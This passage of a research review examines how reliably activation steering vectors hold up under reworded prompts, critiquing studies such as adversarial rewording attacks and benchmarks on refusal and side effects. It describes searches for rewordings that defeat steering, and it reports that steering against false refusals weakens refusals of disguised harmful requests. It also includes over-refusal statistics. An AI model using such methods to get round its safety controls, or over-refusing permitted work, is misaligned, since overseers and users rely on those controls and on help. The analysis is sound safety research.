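Steering is unreliable even when the prompt wording stays the same, so it is hard to test whether a steering vector built from prompts in one format still works with other wordings.

### Variation between questions

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how well steering works on each question separately, whereas earlier researchers had mostly reported averages. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality, beliefs or attitude to risk. One question asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with "No" as option A and "Yes" as option B.

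Their score is based on the margin, which here is the logit of the option that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other option. They measured the margin at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. For example, if the average margin is −1 at strength −1.5, 0.5 without steering and 2 at strength 1.5, the steerability is 1. The slope separates the effect of steering from the model's starting point, so a model that already favours the behaviour has a high margin without steering but zero steerability if the vector does nothing.

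Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. For several behaviours, almost half the questions had a negative slope, so the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour it was meant to encourage. Tan and colleagues call these questions anti-steerable.

Some of the variation came from the option labels, even though the training questions were balanced so that the labels would average out. One vector worked better when the desired option was B, and another when it was A. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter doesn't remove this effect, because the correction changes the starting margin but not the slope. This is probably the study's clearest evidence that steering depends on wording, since the label has nothing to do with the question's meaning. For many behaviours, though, most of the variation remained unexplained.

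### Adding an instruction to the prompt

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors on prompts with an added instruction. For the behaviour "believes it is not being watched by humans", the instruction was either "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or the reverse. They put it in the system prompt or before the user's question, and in some tests the two contradicted each other. The added instructions aren't rewordings, because they tell the model to behave differently.

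Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original format were mostly easy to steer in the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen, and the vectors transferred badly for several behaviours. The rank correlation doesn't measure this overall loss, since it would still be 1 if steering became half as effective for every behaviour.

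To measure transfer, they compared a vector from one prompt setting, A, with a vector built in the setting where they tested it, B:

relative steerability = s(v_A, D_B) / s(v_B, D_B)

Here s is the steerability, v is the vector and D_B is the set of questions in setting B. If the imported vector has a slope of 0.6 and the local one a slope of 1, the relative steerability is 0.6. All vectors for a behaviour had the same length, so differences in the ratio reflect the vectors' directions.

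Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Larger differences in behaviour also went with lower cosine similarity between the vectors, with correlations of −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. A prompt that gives the model a different persona can therefore change the direction that corresponds to a trait. This matters because developers often steer when the prompt leads the model to behave in a way they don't want.

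### Building the vector from different prompts

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) changed the prompts used to build the steering vector rather than the prompt given to the steered model. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the same kinds of behaviour. Braun's master's thesis reports these experiments in more detail.

Each vector was built from prompts in one of seven formats, which combined up to three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples. The test prompts all had the same format.

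All seven kinds of vector moved the average margin in the right direction, and none was clearly better than the others. But the margin moved in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the format. This share also ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. It was between 9.5% and 22.5% for the six easiest behaviours and around half for the six hardest. These figures count any movement in the wrong direction, however small. A fall in the margin from 4 to 3.9 counts even though the answer is as secure as before, so the share of answers that changed for the worse must be smaller.

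Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions when they were built from different prompt formats. The average cosine similarity between two formats ranged from 0.07, almost a right angle, to 0.86. Random variation in the choice of questions can't explain this, because two vectors built from different samples of 200 or more questions in the same format had a similarity above 0.99. Part of the difference comes from where Braun and colleagues recorded the activations. In formats with a filled-in answer, they recorded them at the answer itself. In the other formats, they recorded them at the last token before the answer, before the model has produced it. But even among formats with a filled-in answer, similarity ranged from 0.25 to 0.86.

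Even vectors with different directions tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt formats. Agreement was much weaker on individual questions. For some pairs, questions that responded well to one vector tended to respond badly to the other. The wording of the training prompts therefore seems to have little effect on average success but a larger effect on which questions steering fails on.

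### What predicts reliable steering

A vector built by averaging works best if the activation differences it averages point in similar directions. Let Δᵢ be the difference for question i, and let v be their average. Braun compares the average length of the differences with the length of the vector:

ratio = mean ‖Δᵢ‖ / ‖v‖

The ratio is at least 1. If two differences are both (3, 4), their average is also (3, 4), and the ratio is 1. If they are (3, 4) and (3, −4), each has length 5 but their average, (3, 0), has length 3, so the ratio is 1.67. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel out, which shortens the average and raises the ratio. The ratios clustered around 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and averaged more than 4 for the hardest.

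The other predictor is how well the vector separates the activations for answers that show the behaviour from those for answers that don't. Braun places each activation on the line through the two averages and computes

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[½(σ₊² + σ₋²)]

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two groups on that line and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. A high d′ means little overlap. Behaviours with a high d′, and those whose differences agreed in direction, had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

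How well the differences between pairs agree predicts which behaviours are easy to steer, but it doesn't seem to help in choosing a training prompt. When the training prompts included an instruction, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs were enough to give nearly the final vector, but those vectors steered no better than the others. The instruction probably adds a similar change to every pair, which makes the differences agree whether or not that change controls the behaviour.

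### Searching for the worst rewording

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, reworded the test questions and report that steering broke down in almost all the settings they tried. They conclude that this is a weakness of steering in general, not of any one method.

They used five chat-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and four Qwen models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, and questions about six personas: religion following, conscientiousness, self-improvement, alliance building, impact maximisation and self-awareness. Each persona had 800 questions for building vectors and 100 for testing. They compared four steering methods:

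- Mean difference, the averaged contrast that Tan and colleagues also used.
- PCA, which takes the direction along which the activations vary most.
- ITI, which takes its direction from a probe trained to tell the two kinds of activation apart.
- ODESteer, which moves the activations in several small steps and recalculates the direction at each step.

Three programs reworded the questions. TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms. TextBugger mostly changes letters, for example by swapping two adjacent letters or inserting an extra one. BERT-Attack hides a word and uses a small language model to find replacements that fit the sentence.

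Each program searches for a rewording that makes the steered model give a low probability to the answer that shows the persona. It first deletes each word in turn to see which ones affect that probability most. Starting with the most important word, it tries replacements and keeps the one that lowers the probability most, as long as a similarity score for the whole sentence stays above a threshold. It stops once the probability falls below 0.3.

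Le and Le calculate the effect of steering on a question x as

E(x) = m_steered(x) − m_unsteered(x)

where m is the same margin as before. If x′ is the reworded question, their two measures of robustness are

right-direction rate = share of questions with E(x′) > 0

strength-loss rate = share of questions with E(x′) < E(x)

They calculate both over the questions for which the steered model originally gave the desired answer a probability above 0.3. The table shows five of the 120 combinations of model, method and persona. The first three numeric columns are average probabilities of the desired answer, and each result after rewording is an average over the three programs.

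| Model, method and persona | Unsteered, original wording | Steered, original wording | Steered, reworded | Right-direction rate, original | Right-direction rate, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, mean difference, conscientiousness | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 97% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ODESteer, religion following | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 64% | 51% |
| Qwen3 14B, PCA, self-improvement | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 74% | 10% |
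| Qwen3 14B, mean difference, alliance building | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 93% | 28% |
| Qwen3 30B, PCA, conscientiousness | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 50% | 50% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to "64%" in the right-direction rate, comes from the third row. The drop is 64 percentage points, and the fourth row, from the appendix, shows a slightly larger drop of 65 points.

### Why the fall in probability isn't a measure of steering

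Le and Le describe the steered model's probabilities after rewording as a collapse to about 0.25 or below. Much of the uniformity in these numbers comes from the stopping rule. Every successful search ends just after the probability falls below 0.3, so when most searches succeed, the average must be somewhat below 0.3.

The fall also doesn't show that steering stopped working, because steering often had little effect in the first place. On conscientiousness, Qwen3 30B gave the desired answer a probability of 0.94 without steering and 0.93 or 0.94 with each of the four methods. Rewording lowered the steered probability to 0.14 or 0.15. The simplest explanation is that rewording would have affected the unsteered model in much the same way. In 77 of the 120 combinations, steering raised the average probability by 0.02 or less, or lowered it. For the smallest Qwen model, it never raised the average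 by more than 0.01.

The steering may have been too weak. Le and Le describe PCA and ITI as producing vectors of length 1, and they added these vectors at strength 1, although activations can be hundreds of units long. Tan and colleagues preferred mean-difference vectors partly because finding a suitable strength for vectors of length 1 takes extra work.

Even where steering clearly worked, losing its effect would not be enough to explain how far the probability fell after rewording. ODESteer raised Llama's probability on religion following from 0.56 to 0.78. If rewording had only cancelled the steering, the probability would have returned to about 0.56, but it fell to 0.25. In all 120 combinations, the probability after rewording was below the unsteered model's probability on the original question. Either steering began to push hard in the wrong direction, or the rewordings changed the model's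 answer independently of steering.

Measuring added sensitivity requires four scores, and three are available. The missing one is the unsteered model's score on the reworded questions. Le and Le must have calculated it, because the formula for E(x′) subtracts it, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports it.

The search may also have changed what some questions mean. A replacement word can fit the sentence but mean the opposite of the original, and adding or removing "not" barely changes many similarity scores. The persona questions ask whether the model would make a particular statement, so changing one word of the statement can justifiably change the answer. Le and Le don't report having people check the rewordings.

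### Evidence that rewording weakens steering

The two robustness rates are better evidence because they compare the steered and unsteered models on the same reworded question. In the first row of the table, steering pushed Llama in the right direction on 97% of the original questions and 52% of the reworded ones. With mean difference on Qwen3 14B, the rate for alliance building fell from 93% to 28%. These results support the claim that the effect of steering depends on wording.

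These results are weaker than they look, for two reasons. First, the right-direction rate ignores the size of the effect. The 64-point drop occurred where steering had raised the average probability only from 0.80 to 0.81, so many of the steering effects that reversed may have been tiny. Second, the search tends to select rewordings on which steering is weak. It minimises the steered model's margin, which is the unsteered margin plus the effect of steering, so it will tend to find wordings that lower either one. Even if the effect varied only at random between wordings, the chosen rewording would usually show a smaller effect than the original.

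For the same reason, a strength-loss rate of 50% is roughly what chance would produce without any search, and a rate somewhat above 50% is no surprise with one. Le and Le write that strength fell in almost every case and that the rate often exceeded 90%. In the appendix, which covers all five models, it exceeds 90% in 10 of the 120 combinations, eight of them with Llama. In 29 combinations it is below 50%, meaning that steering more often got stronger or stayed the same. On impact maximisation, for example, steering weakened on only 19% to 44% of questions for Qwen3 4B. The loss of strength is consistent in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 14B, and much less so in the other three models. (The main table's results for Qwen3 30B match those that the appendix gives for three different personas, so those rows are probably mislabelled.)

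Some of the apparently stable results may come from a vector that doesn't represent the persona. With PCA on Qwen3 30B, the right-direction rate was about 50% for all six personas, both before and after rewording. A vector that pushed the model toward "Yes" on every question, however it was worded, would give this result if "Yes" were the desired answer about half the time, but it would be useless for steering. Tan and colleagues found preferences for one label, which makes this explanation plausible, though Le and Le describe the 50% rates only as chance performance.

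Two controls would make the experiment much more informative. Testing steering on a random sample of the rewordings the programs generate would show how well it works when the rewordings aren't selected to make it fail. Running the same search against the unsteered model would show how often the programs succeed when there is no steering to defeat. Without these controls, the study measures something like the worst-prompt score that Cao and colleagues used, and it has the same limitation.

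### Choosing a layer

A developer also has to decide where to add the vector. Le and Le used LayerNavigator, which scores each layer on how well it separates the two kinds of activation and on how consistently the individual differences point along the vector, and adds the two scores. They then reworded the 800 training questions, rebuilt the vectors and ran the method again.

The layer chosen for steering often changed when the questions were reworded. The abstract gives a maximum shift of 17 positions, but the main table lists a shift of 20 and the appendix one of 21. The new choice was usually further than the original from the layer that worked best in an exhaustive test. In some settings, however, the original choice was already poor. For Qwen3 30B with PCA on religion following, the chosen layer was 35 layers from the best one with the original questions and 10 with the reworded ones.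 If steering does little at any layer, chance partly determines which layer ranks best, and a large shift may make little difference.

This test is about a developer's choice of training questions, so its results don't apply directly to users who reword a prompt after the layer is fixed. It did suggest a partial remedy, which is to build the vectors from reworded questions. For PCA and mean difference, these vectors steered better on reworded test questions, mainly in the larger models, and usually did no worse on the original ones. ITI improved less and ODESteer hardly at all. LayerNavigator often failed to find the layer where the new vectors worked best, so a developer relying on it would miss some of the gain.

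### Steering under ordinary paraphrases

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, found a more favourable result with paraphrases not selected to cause failures. They asked models whether an argument was logically valid. Models tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with absurd conclusions, such as "Some apples are institutions". The steering vector was the average activation when a model judged an argument correctly minus the average when it judged wrongly.

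Each model's score is its accuracy divided by its content effect, which is an average of the accuracy gaps between believable and unbelievable arguments and between valid and invalid ones. Under the original template, steering raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58% to 74% and cut its content effect from 44 points to 6. For Gemma 2 9B, steering cut the content effect from 8.5 points to 1.9 but also lowered accuracy from 85% to 83%.

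In one robustness test, the steering vectors came from the original template, but a different template was drawn at random for testing. GPT-4.5 wrote the new templates, partly by paraphrasing the original and partly by guessing the instruction from five solved examples. The new instructions include analysing the argument's "formal logical structure" and deciding whether the conclusion "logically follows". Steering remained effective on all three models tested, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, although the results were noisier.

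This is good evidence that a vector built with one template can work with others, but the published curves seem to pool the templates, so a failure on one of them could go unnoticed. The ratio used as a score is also very sensitive to changes in the content effect when that effect is small. For Qwen 2.5 7B under the original template, the content effect fell from 5.4 points to 1.0 and the ratio rose from 16 to 94, while accuracy improved by only one point.

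The kind of steering used may also have been less sensitive to paraphrasing. Negative strengths generally made the models more accurate on valid arguments, and positive strengths generally made them more accurate on invalid ones. A vector would have this effect if it mostly moved a model toward one of the two answers. Every template asks for the same two answers, so this effect could survive a reworded instruction more easily than the effect of a vector that depends on how the model reads the question.

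Valentino and colleagues reworded the instructions but not the arguments, whereas Le and Le changed words in the statements that the model had to judge. The two results are compatible, because steering can still work on average when someone paraphrases the instructions, yet weaken when a program chooses a rewording of the question because the steered model does badly on it.

Paraphrasing the prompt also changed which steering strength worked best. Developers have to choose a strength before they see what users write, so performance at that fixed strength matters more than the best result at any strength. Larger changes to the prompt had larger effects. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best strength was −1.5 when the prompt contained only the question and +0.9 when it also included four solved examples, so the best direction reversed. Valentino and colleagues may have rebuilt the vector for the longer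 prompts, which could also explain the reversal. They didn't test paraphrases on their conditional method, which raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 78% to 93%. That method compares each argument's activations with stored examples and uses the closest ones to choose the steering direction, so a rewording that changed which examples were closest could make it steer the model the wrong way.

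## The same model with and without an intervention

To measure added sensitivity, a study has to score one model on two versions of a prompt, both with the intervention and without it. For steering, Goyal and Daumé come closest to doing this. They ask whether steering changes only what the developer wants to change, and they divide that question into three parts:

- General specificity: whether the steered model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities such as arithmetic.
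- Control specificity: whether it keeps behaviour closely related to the target. A model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
- Robust specificity: whether it keeps that related behaviour when the prompts differ from those used to build the vector.

They steered four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B) with five methods. The first two are the mean difference and the linear probe. The third trains the vector directly to make the wanted answers more likely, and the fourth, ReFT-r1, combines that objective with the probe's. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, takes a direction, subtracts part of its overlap with a direction for the behaviour the developer wants to keep, and removes the result from the activations.

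### Steering toward a supplied passage

In one experiment, Goyal and Daumé tried to make models answer from a passage in the prompt even when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. For a question about who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship, the original passage names the Arkansas Razorbacks, who did win, and an altered passage names the Duke Blue Devils. They used 256 training examples. Some of the wanted examples paired an altered passage with the altered answer. Others paired a question without a passage with the original answer, to preserve the model's own knowledge. The unwanted examples paired an altered passage with the original answer.

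They then tested 500 questions in three forms. With the altered passage, steering raised the share of answers that matched the passage, as intended, by 8 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model and method. Without a passage, accuracy changed by between −7 and +5 points. In the third form, the question followed a distractor, which is a passage on a related topic that doesn't answer the question. For the 1994 question, the distractor was about the Kentucky Wildcats winning in 1996. Accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points in all 20 combinations of model and method.

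Goyal and Daumé report changes from the unsteered model and also give that model's scores, so all four cells are available. These are the results for the mean difference.

| Correct answers | Unsteered, no passage | Unsteered, distractor | Steered, no passage | Steered, distractor | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 46% | 48% | 25% | 20 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42% | 25% | 40% | 4% | 19 points |
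| Llama 3.2 3B | 32% | 22% | 27% | 4% | 13 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18% | 14% | 20% | 1% | 15 points |

A distractor lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 3 points before steering and by 23 points after it. Across all five methods, the drop grew by 7 to 29 points. The smaller increases don't show that the smaller models were more resistant. Gemma answered only 14% of questions correctly with a distractor before steering, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

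Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering made the models rely more on irrelevant or misleading passages. That is the most likely explanation, but the score only measures whether the reply matches the original answer. Both "Kentucky Wildcats" and "the passage doesn't give the 1994 winner" count as wrong, though the second is a reasonable reply from a model steered to stay with the passage. Counting the replies that repeat the distractor would distinguish these two cases.

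In their other experiment, steering against false refusals mostly preserved refusals of plainly harmful requests but weakened refusals of disguised ones.

### Why robustness fell

To explain the second result, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations at the last token of each request, taken from one middle-to-late layer, along the two directions in which they varied most. Disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones. The steering vector pushes toward compliance along the direction that separates harmless requests from refused ones, so it also pushes the disguised requests toward compliance.

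The plots show two directions out of thousands. If disguised requests lie near harmless ones, that would explain why a disguise works on the unsteered model too. Steering would make things worse only if many disguised requests were already close to the point where the model switches from refusing to answering. An equal push would then make the model answer them while it still refused plainly harmful requests. The same margin effect makes a half-strength vector increase flips.

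Goyal and Daumé offer no such analysis for the passages, but the training examples suggest a cause. Every passage in them answered the question, so the vector may have strengthened reliance on any passage, relevant or not. Adding distractors, paired with the original answers, to the training examples would be an easy fix to try, though Goyal and Daumé warn that, for disguised requests, tuning on known attacks may not carry over to new ones.

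By the earlier vector arithmetic, removing a direction can't widen the gap between two prompts' activations at the edited layer and token. Yet under partial orthogonalisation, the accuracy gap between prompts with and without a distractor grew by 9 to 25 points, so the limit at one layer evidently doesn't carry over to the answers. Goyal and Daumé edited a single token position, so later layers could still draw on the passage through the other tokens.

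### How close this is to a test of rewording

A distractor leaves the question and its correct answer unchanged, and it passes the test that Romanou and colleagues use for harmless edits because it removes nothing the reader needs. But it adds a factual claim, and the steering was meant to make the model give such claims more weight. The results show that steering can make a model more sensitive to a change that shouldn't matter, but they don't show that it would make a model more sensitive to a paraphrase of the question, which adds no claim.

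Three further limits apply. Each question has only one distractor, so the results can't show how scores vary across many versions of a prompt. Unlike the prompts with a distractor, the prompts without a passage resemble part of the training data, so familiarity may explain some of the added gap. The scores are averages, so they don't show how many individual answers flipped.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, a 2026 paper on models that adopt users' wrong suggestions, uses a similar design. Its steering vector is the average difference in activations between questions with a wrong suggestion from the user and the same questions without it. The researchers try each layer and strength on both versions and keep the setting that most improves answers to questions with a suggestion, regardless of any damage to the neutral questions. Adding the same vector to both versions doesn't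 change the difference between their activations at that layer, so any narrowing of the gap in behaviour has to come from later layers. A wrong suggestion, like a distractor, adds content to the prompt rather than just rewording it.

No published study appears to report a model's scores with and without a steering vector that changes an alignment behaviour, on both the original prompts and strict rewordings. Le and Le reworded the questions but left out the unsteered scores. The studies that report all four sets of scores tested other interventions: Choi fine-tuned for search relevance, Xue and colleagues used refusal training, and Sadanandan and Behzadan edited a model to reduce answer flips on X-ray questions.

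### Changing the answer labels

Relabelling the options of a multiple-choice question from A and B to 1 and 2 changes the prompt's wording with little or no change to its meaning. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) included this change in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a set of stress tests for steering. They chose each method's strength once, on separate data, and then kept it fixed, as a developer would have to. The table shows results on questions about refusal for the mean difference and for ITI, the probe-based method.

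| Model and method | Unsteered, A/B | Steered, A/B | Steered, 1/2 | Average probability of the wanted option, steered, A/B | Same, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mean difference | 74% | 82% | 56% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ITI | 74% | 76% | 60% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B, mean difference | 32% | 54% | 40% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 7B, ITI | 32% | 74% | 58% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, mean difference | 68% | 76% | 78% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
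| Llama 2 7B Chat, mean difference | 66% | 78% | 82% | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The first three numeric columns give the share of questions on which the model chose the wanted option. New labels lowered this share by 14 to 26 points for the steered Qwen and Gemma models and hardly changed it for the Llama models. All the shares are multiples of 2%, so each test probably had 50 questions, and a change of 2 to 4 points would be one or two answers.

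The published scores don't include the unsteered model with the new labels, so they can't show whether steering made Qwen more sensitive to the labels. If the unsteered model's score would have fallen from 74% to 48%, steering still adds 8 points with the new labels, and the model was just as sensitive before. If the score would have stayed at 74%, steering raises it by 8 points with the original labels but lowers it by 18 with the new ones, which accounts for all 26 points of sensitivity.

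Ding and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the wanted option's average probability under stress by its average probability in the ordinary test, and they require a ratio of at least 0.80. Qwen with the mean difference gets 0.92 for the new labels, even though its share of wanted answers fell by 26 points. Many of its probabilities must have been just above one half, where a small shift changes the answer.

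The benchmark's largest apparent drops under new labels are on hallucination questions in Llama 2 7B. But the model's ordinary hallucination scores match its corrigibility scores in every digit, which looks like a copying error. Steered models also fell to around 50% when the questions were encoded. Ding and colleagues treat this as brittleness in the steering, but 50% is chance level for two options, and models of this size may not be able to decode the questions with or without steering.

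The format of the answer can also distort a comparison in the other direction, by making an ability look preserved when the score could not have shown a loss. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, Gemma 2 2B scored zero on school arithmetic both before and after steering, largely because it ignored the required answer format. When they marked the answers more leniently, the steered and unsteered models did perform about equally.

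### Translated prompts

In the evaluation suite *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) compare steered and unsteered models on the same requests in different languages. They test 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Steering is meant to make replies express a chosen concept. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expresses the concept and, separately, on how well it addresses the request.

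The table compares English with the average of Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish for the smaller model. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model in the same language.

| Method | Gain in the concept, English | Same, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Same, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
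| A-PSR (learned direction, strength adapts to each token) | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer (a second network writes the vector) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| FLAS (a second network moves the activations in steps) | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

For most methods, the intended effect persisted after translation, but the side effect grew. Relevance fell further in the other languages under 11 of the 13 methods in the full table, although for one of these the difference was only 0.001.

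When steering affects two languages differently, the gap between them changes, so these columns bear on whether steering adds sensitivity. With HyperSteer, the relevance gap between English and the other languages shifted by 0.38 in English's favor. If the unsteered model already did worse in the other languages, as a small model probably would, steering widened the gap by that amount. Steering may have narrowed the gap if the unsteered model did better in those languages. We can't tell which happened from the table, because it lists only the changes from the unsteered scores.

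Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning also widened the difference, by 0.09 and 0.17, so the pattern isn't specific to editing activations. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the English requests, which favours English. Translation also tests how well a model knows a language, not only its sensitivity to wording, so it is a poor substitute for paraphrasing.

Sample sensitivity, one of the suite's measures, is how much an intervention's result depends on the examples used to build the vector. Yang and colleagues build each intervention five times from different subsets of 24 training examples and take the standard deviation of the resulting improvement. They don't reword the user's prompt, so the measure doesn't show sensitivity to prompt wording.

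### Side effects on other behaviour

If steering regularly has unintended effects on behaviour, it could also change sensitivity to wording. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, initiative and detecting harmful intent, affects all the others. They tested Gemma 3 at 4 and 12 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 7B.

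For every behaviour that they could steer reliably, the researchers ran 96 prompts at five steering strengths, four times each. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The researchers then fitted a line to score against strength for each prompt and averaged the slopes. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and other behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, while steering in random directions moved scores by about 0.007.

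Developers sometimes check for side effects by measuring the angle between two steering vectors, assuming that similar directions have similar effects. Even the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. This is partly because similarity is symmetric, while side effects can depend on which behavior is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

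This makes it less reliable to predict added sensitivity by comparing a new steering vector with the direction Heo and colleagues found, which seems to track how a prompt is phrased. The angle between the two, small or large, would be weak evidence of how the vector affects sensitivity. Ong and colleagues have a better method, which uses only unsteered runs to estimate how adding a vector would affect the later layers. It correctly predicted whether a flagged side effect would raise or lower a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases.

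But their design can't detect whether steering adds sensitivity to wording, because that requires comparing replies to different wordings of the same request. The judge scores one reply at a time, and each of the 96 prompts is a different request. Their data do include a slope for each prompt, so rewording the 96 prompts and refitting the slopes would show whether steering's side effects depend on phrasing.

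*SteeringSafety*, a 2025 benchmark by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, makes a similar comparison across 17 safety and reasoning datasets. The side effects of steering were largest for social behaviour, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgement, while reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. Steering therefore seems to disturb behaviour most easily where it is already sensitive to wording. Testing only reasoning would make steering look nearly free of side effects.

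Yang and colleagues average eleven such measures, each scaled to its possible range. On Gemma 2 9B, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2 and worsened the other measures by an average of 12% of their range. Any method that edits activations and expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects. Some weak settings improved the other measures slightly, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement, so the side effects aren't just general damage.

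### The size of the vector

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models*, derive how the benefits and costs of steering grow with the size of the vector, r. They score alignment, B, from −1 (the model always misbehaves) to +1 (it never does). If steering separates good answers from bad ones well enough in the final layer, then

B(r) ≥ tanh(kr + arctanh B₀)

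where B₀ is the score without steering and k is a constant that depends on the model and the direction. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1 that is nearly straight in the middle, and arctanh is its inverse. Over that middle stretch, alignment rises in proportion to r.

For helpfulness, the probability P of a correct answer to an unrelated question, they derive

P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 + β²r²/2)]

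with high probability. P₀ is the value without steering, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the question. For small r, the right side falls with the square of r. Take B₀ = 0, P₀ = 0.9 and all the constants equal to 1. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the alignment gain from 0.10 to 0.20, and it quadruples the loss of helpfulness from 0.00045 to 0.0018. A small vector therefore buys alignment cheaply. For large r, the model ends up guessing.

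The formula for helpfulness gives an upper limit, which is loose for small vectors. Wolf and colleagues find that α is at most 0.5. With P₀ = 0.9, the limit without steering is about 0.95, which is 0.05 above P₀, and this gap is much larger than the loss in the example. True helpfulness could fall in a straight line, or not at all, without exceeding the limit. The support for the quadratic shape comes mostly from their experiments on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, in which alignment and helpfulness changed roughly as predicted.

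The theory covers one prompt at a time, but the first formula also gives a prediction about wording. Suppose two wordings of a prompt start at B₀ = −0.99 and −0.90, k is the same for both, and the limit holds exactly.

| kr | Alignment, wording 1 | Alignment, wording 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.99 | −0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −0.57 | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

As in the earlier example with margins, sensitivity peaks at a moderate vector size. Vectors around that size also look the most efficient, because alignment rises fastest there and helpfulness has barely dropped. A developer who picks the smallest vector that works on one prompt may therefore choose one in this range.

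### Training that reshapes activations

Some safety training targets a model's activations by changing its weights, so nothing has to be added while the model runs. Circuit breakers, introduced by Zou, Phan and colleagues in 2024, train a model to move its activations on harmful content away from where they were, while keeping its activations on harmless content in place. Latent adversarial training, as described in the 2026 paper *Latent Personality Alignment*, finds the small changes to the activations that most damage the model's answer, then trains the model to answer correctly despite them. Earlier versions used at least 150,000 harmless examples and up to 4,500 harmful ones, while the paper's variant uses 66 statements about personality traits.

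Latent adversarial training could plausibly affect prompt sensitivity. Liu and Chu's bound has two factors, the gap between two prompts' activations and the rate at which the answer changes as activations shift. Copying activations from one prompt to the other sets the gap to zero, whereas training a model to withstand shifts in its activations should lower the rate. This would reduce sensitivity to rewording only if the shifts used in training resemble those that rewording causes. The method could also increase sensitivity, because a model trained to keep refusing however its activations shift may refuse more of the harmless requests whose activations lie near those of harmful ones, and how near they lie depends partly on their wording.

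Circuit breakers might also make a model more sensitive to wording. A request for help with a prop knife might seem harmless in one phrasing and resemble the harmful examples in another, and the training would then affect the two phrasings differently. The training would add no sensitivity on harmless requests if the second objective held their activations in place under every wording.

No published study appears to have tested either method on several wordings of the same harmless request. The available figures are false-refusal rates for single wordings, such as those in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a 2025 paper on training models to refuse while randomly removing the direction linked to refusal.

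| Harmless requests refused | Refusal training | Refusal training with augmented data | Circuit breakers | Adversarial training | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 20.0% | 16.5% | 28.5% | 29.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.0% | 36.0% | 27.0% | not tested | 8.5% |
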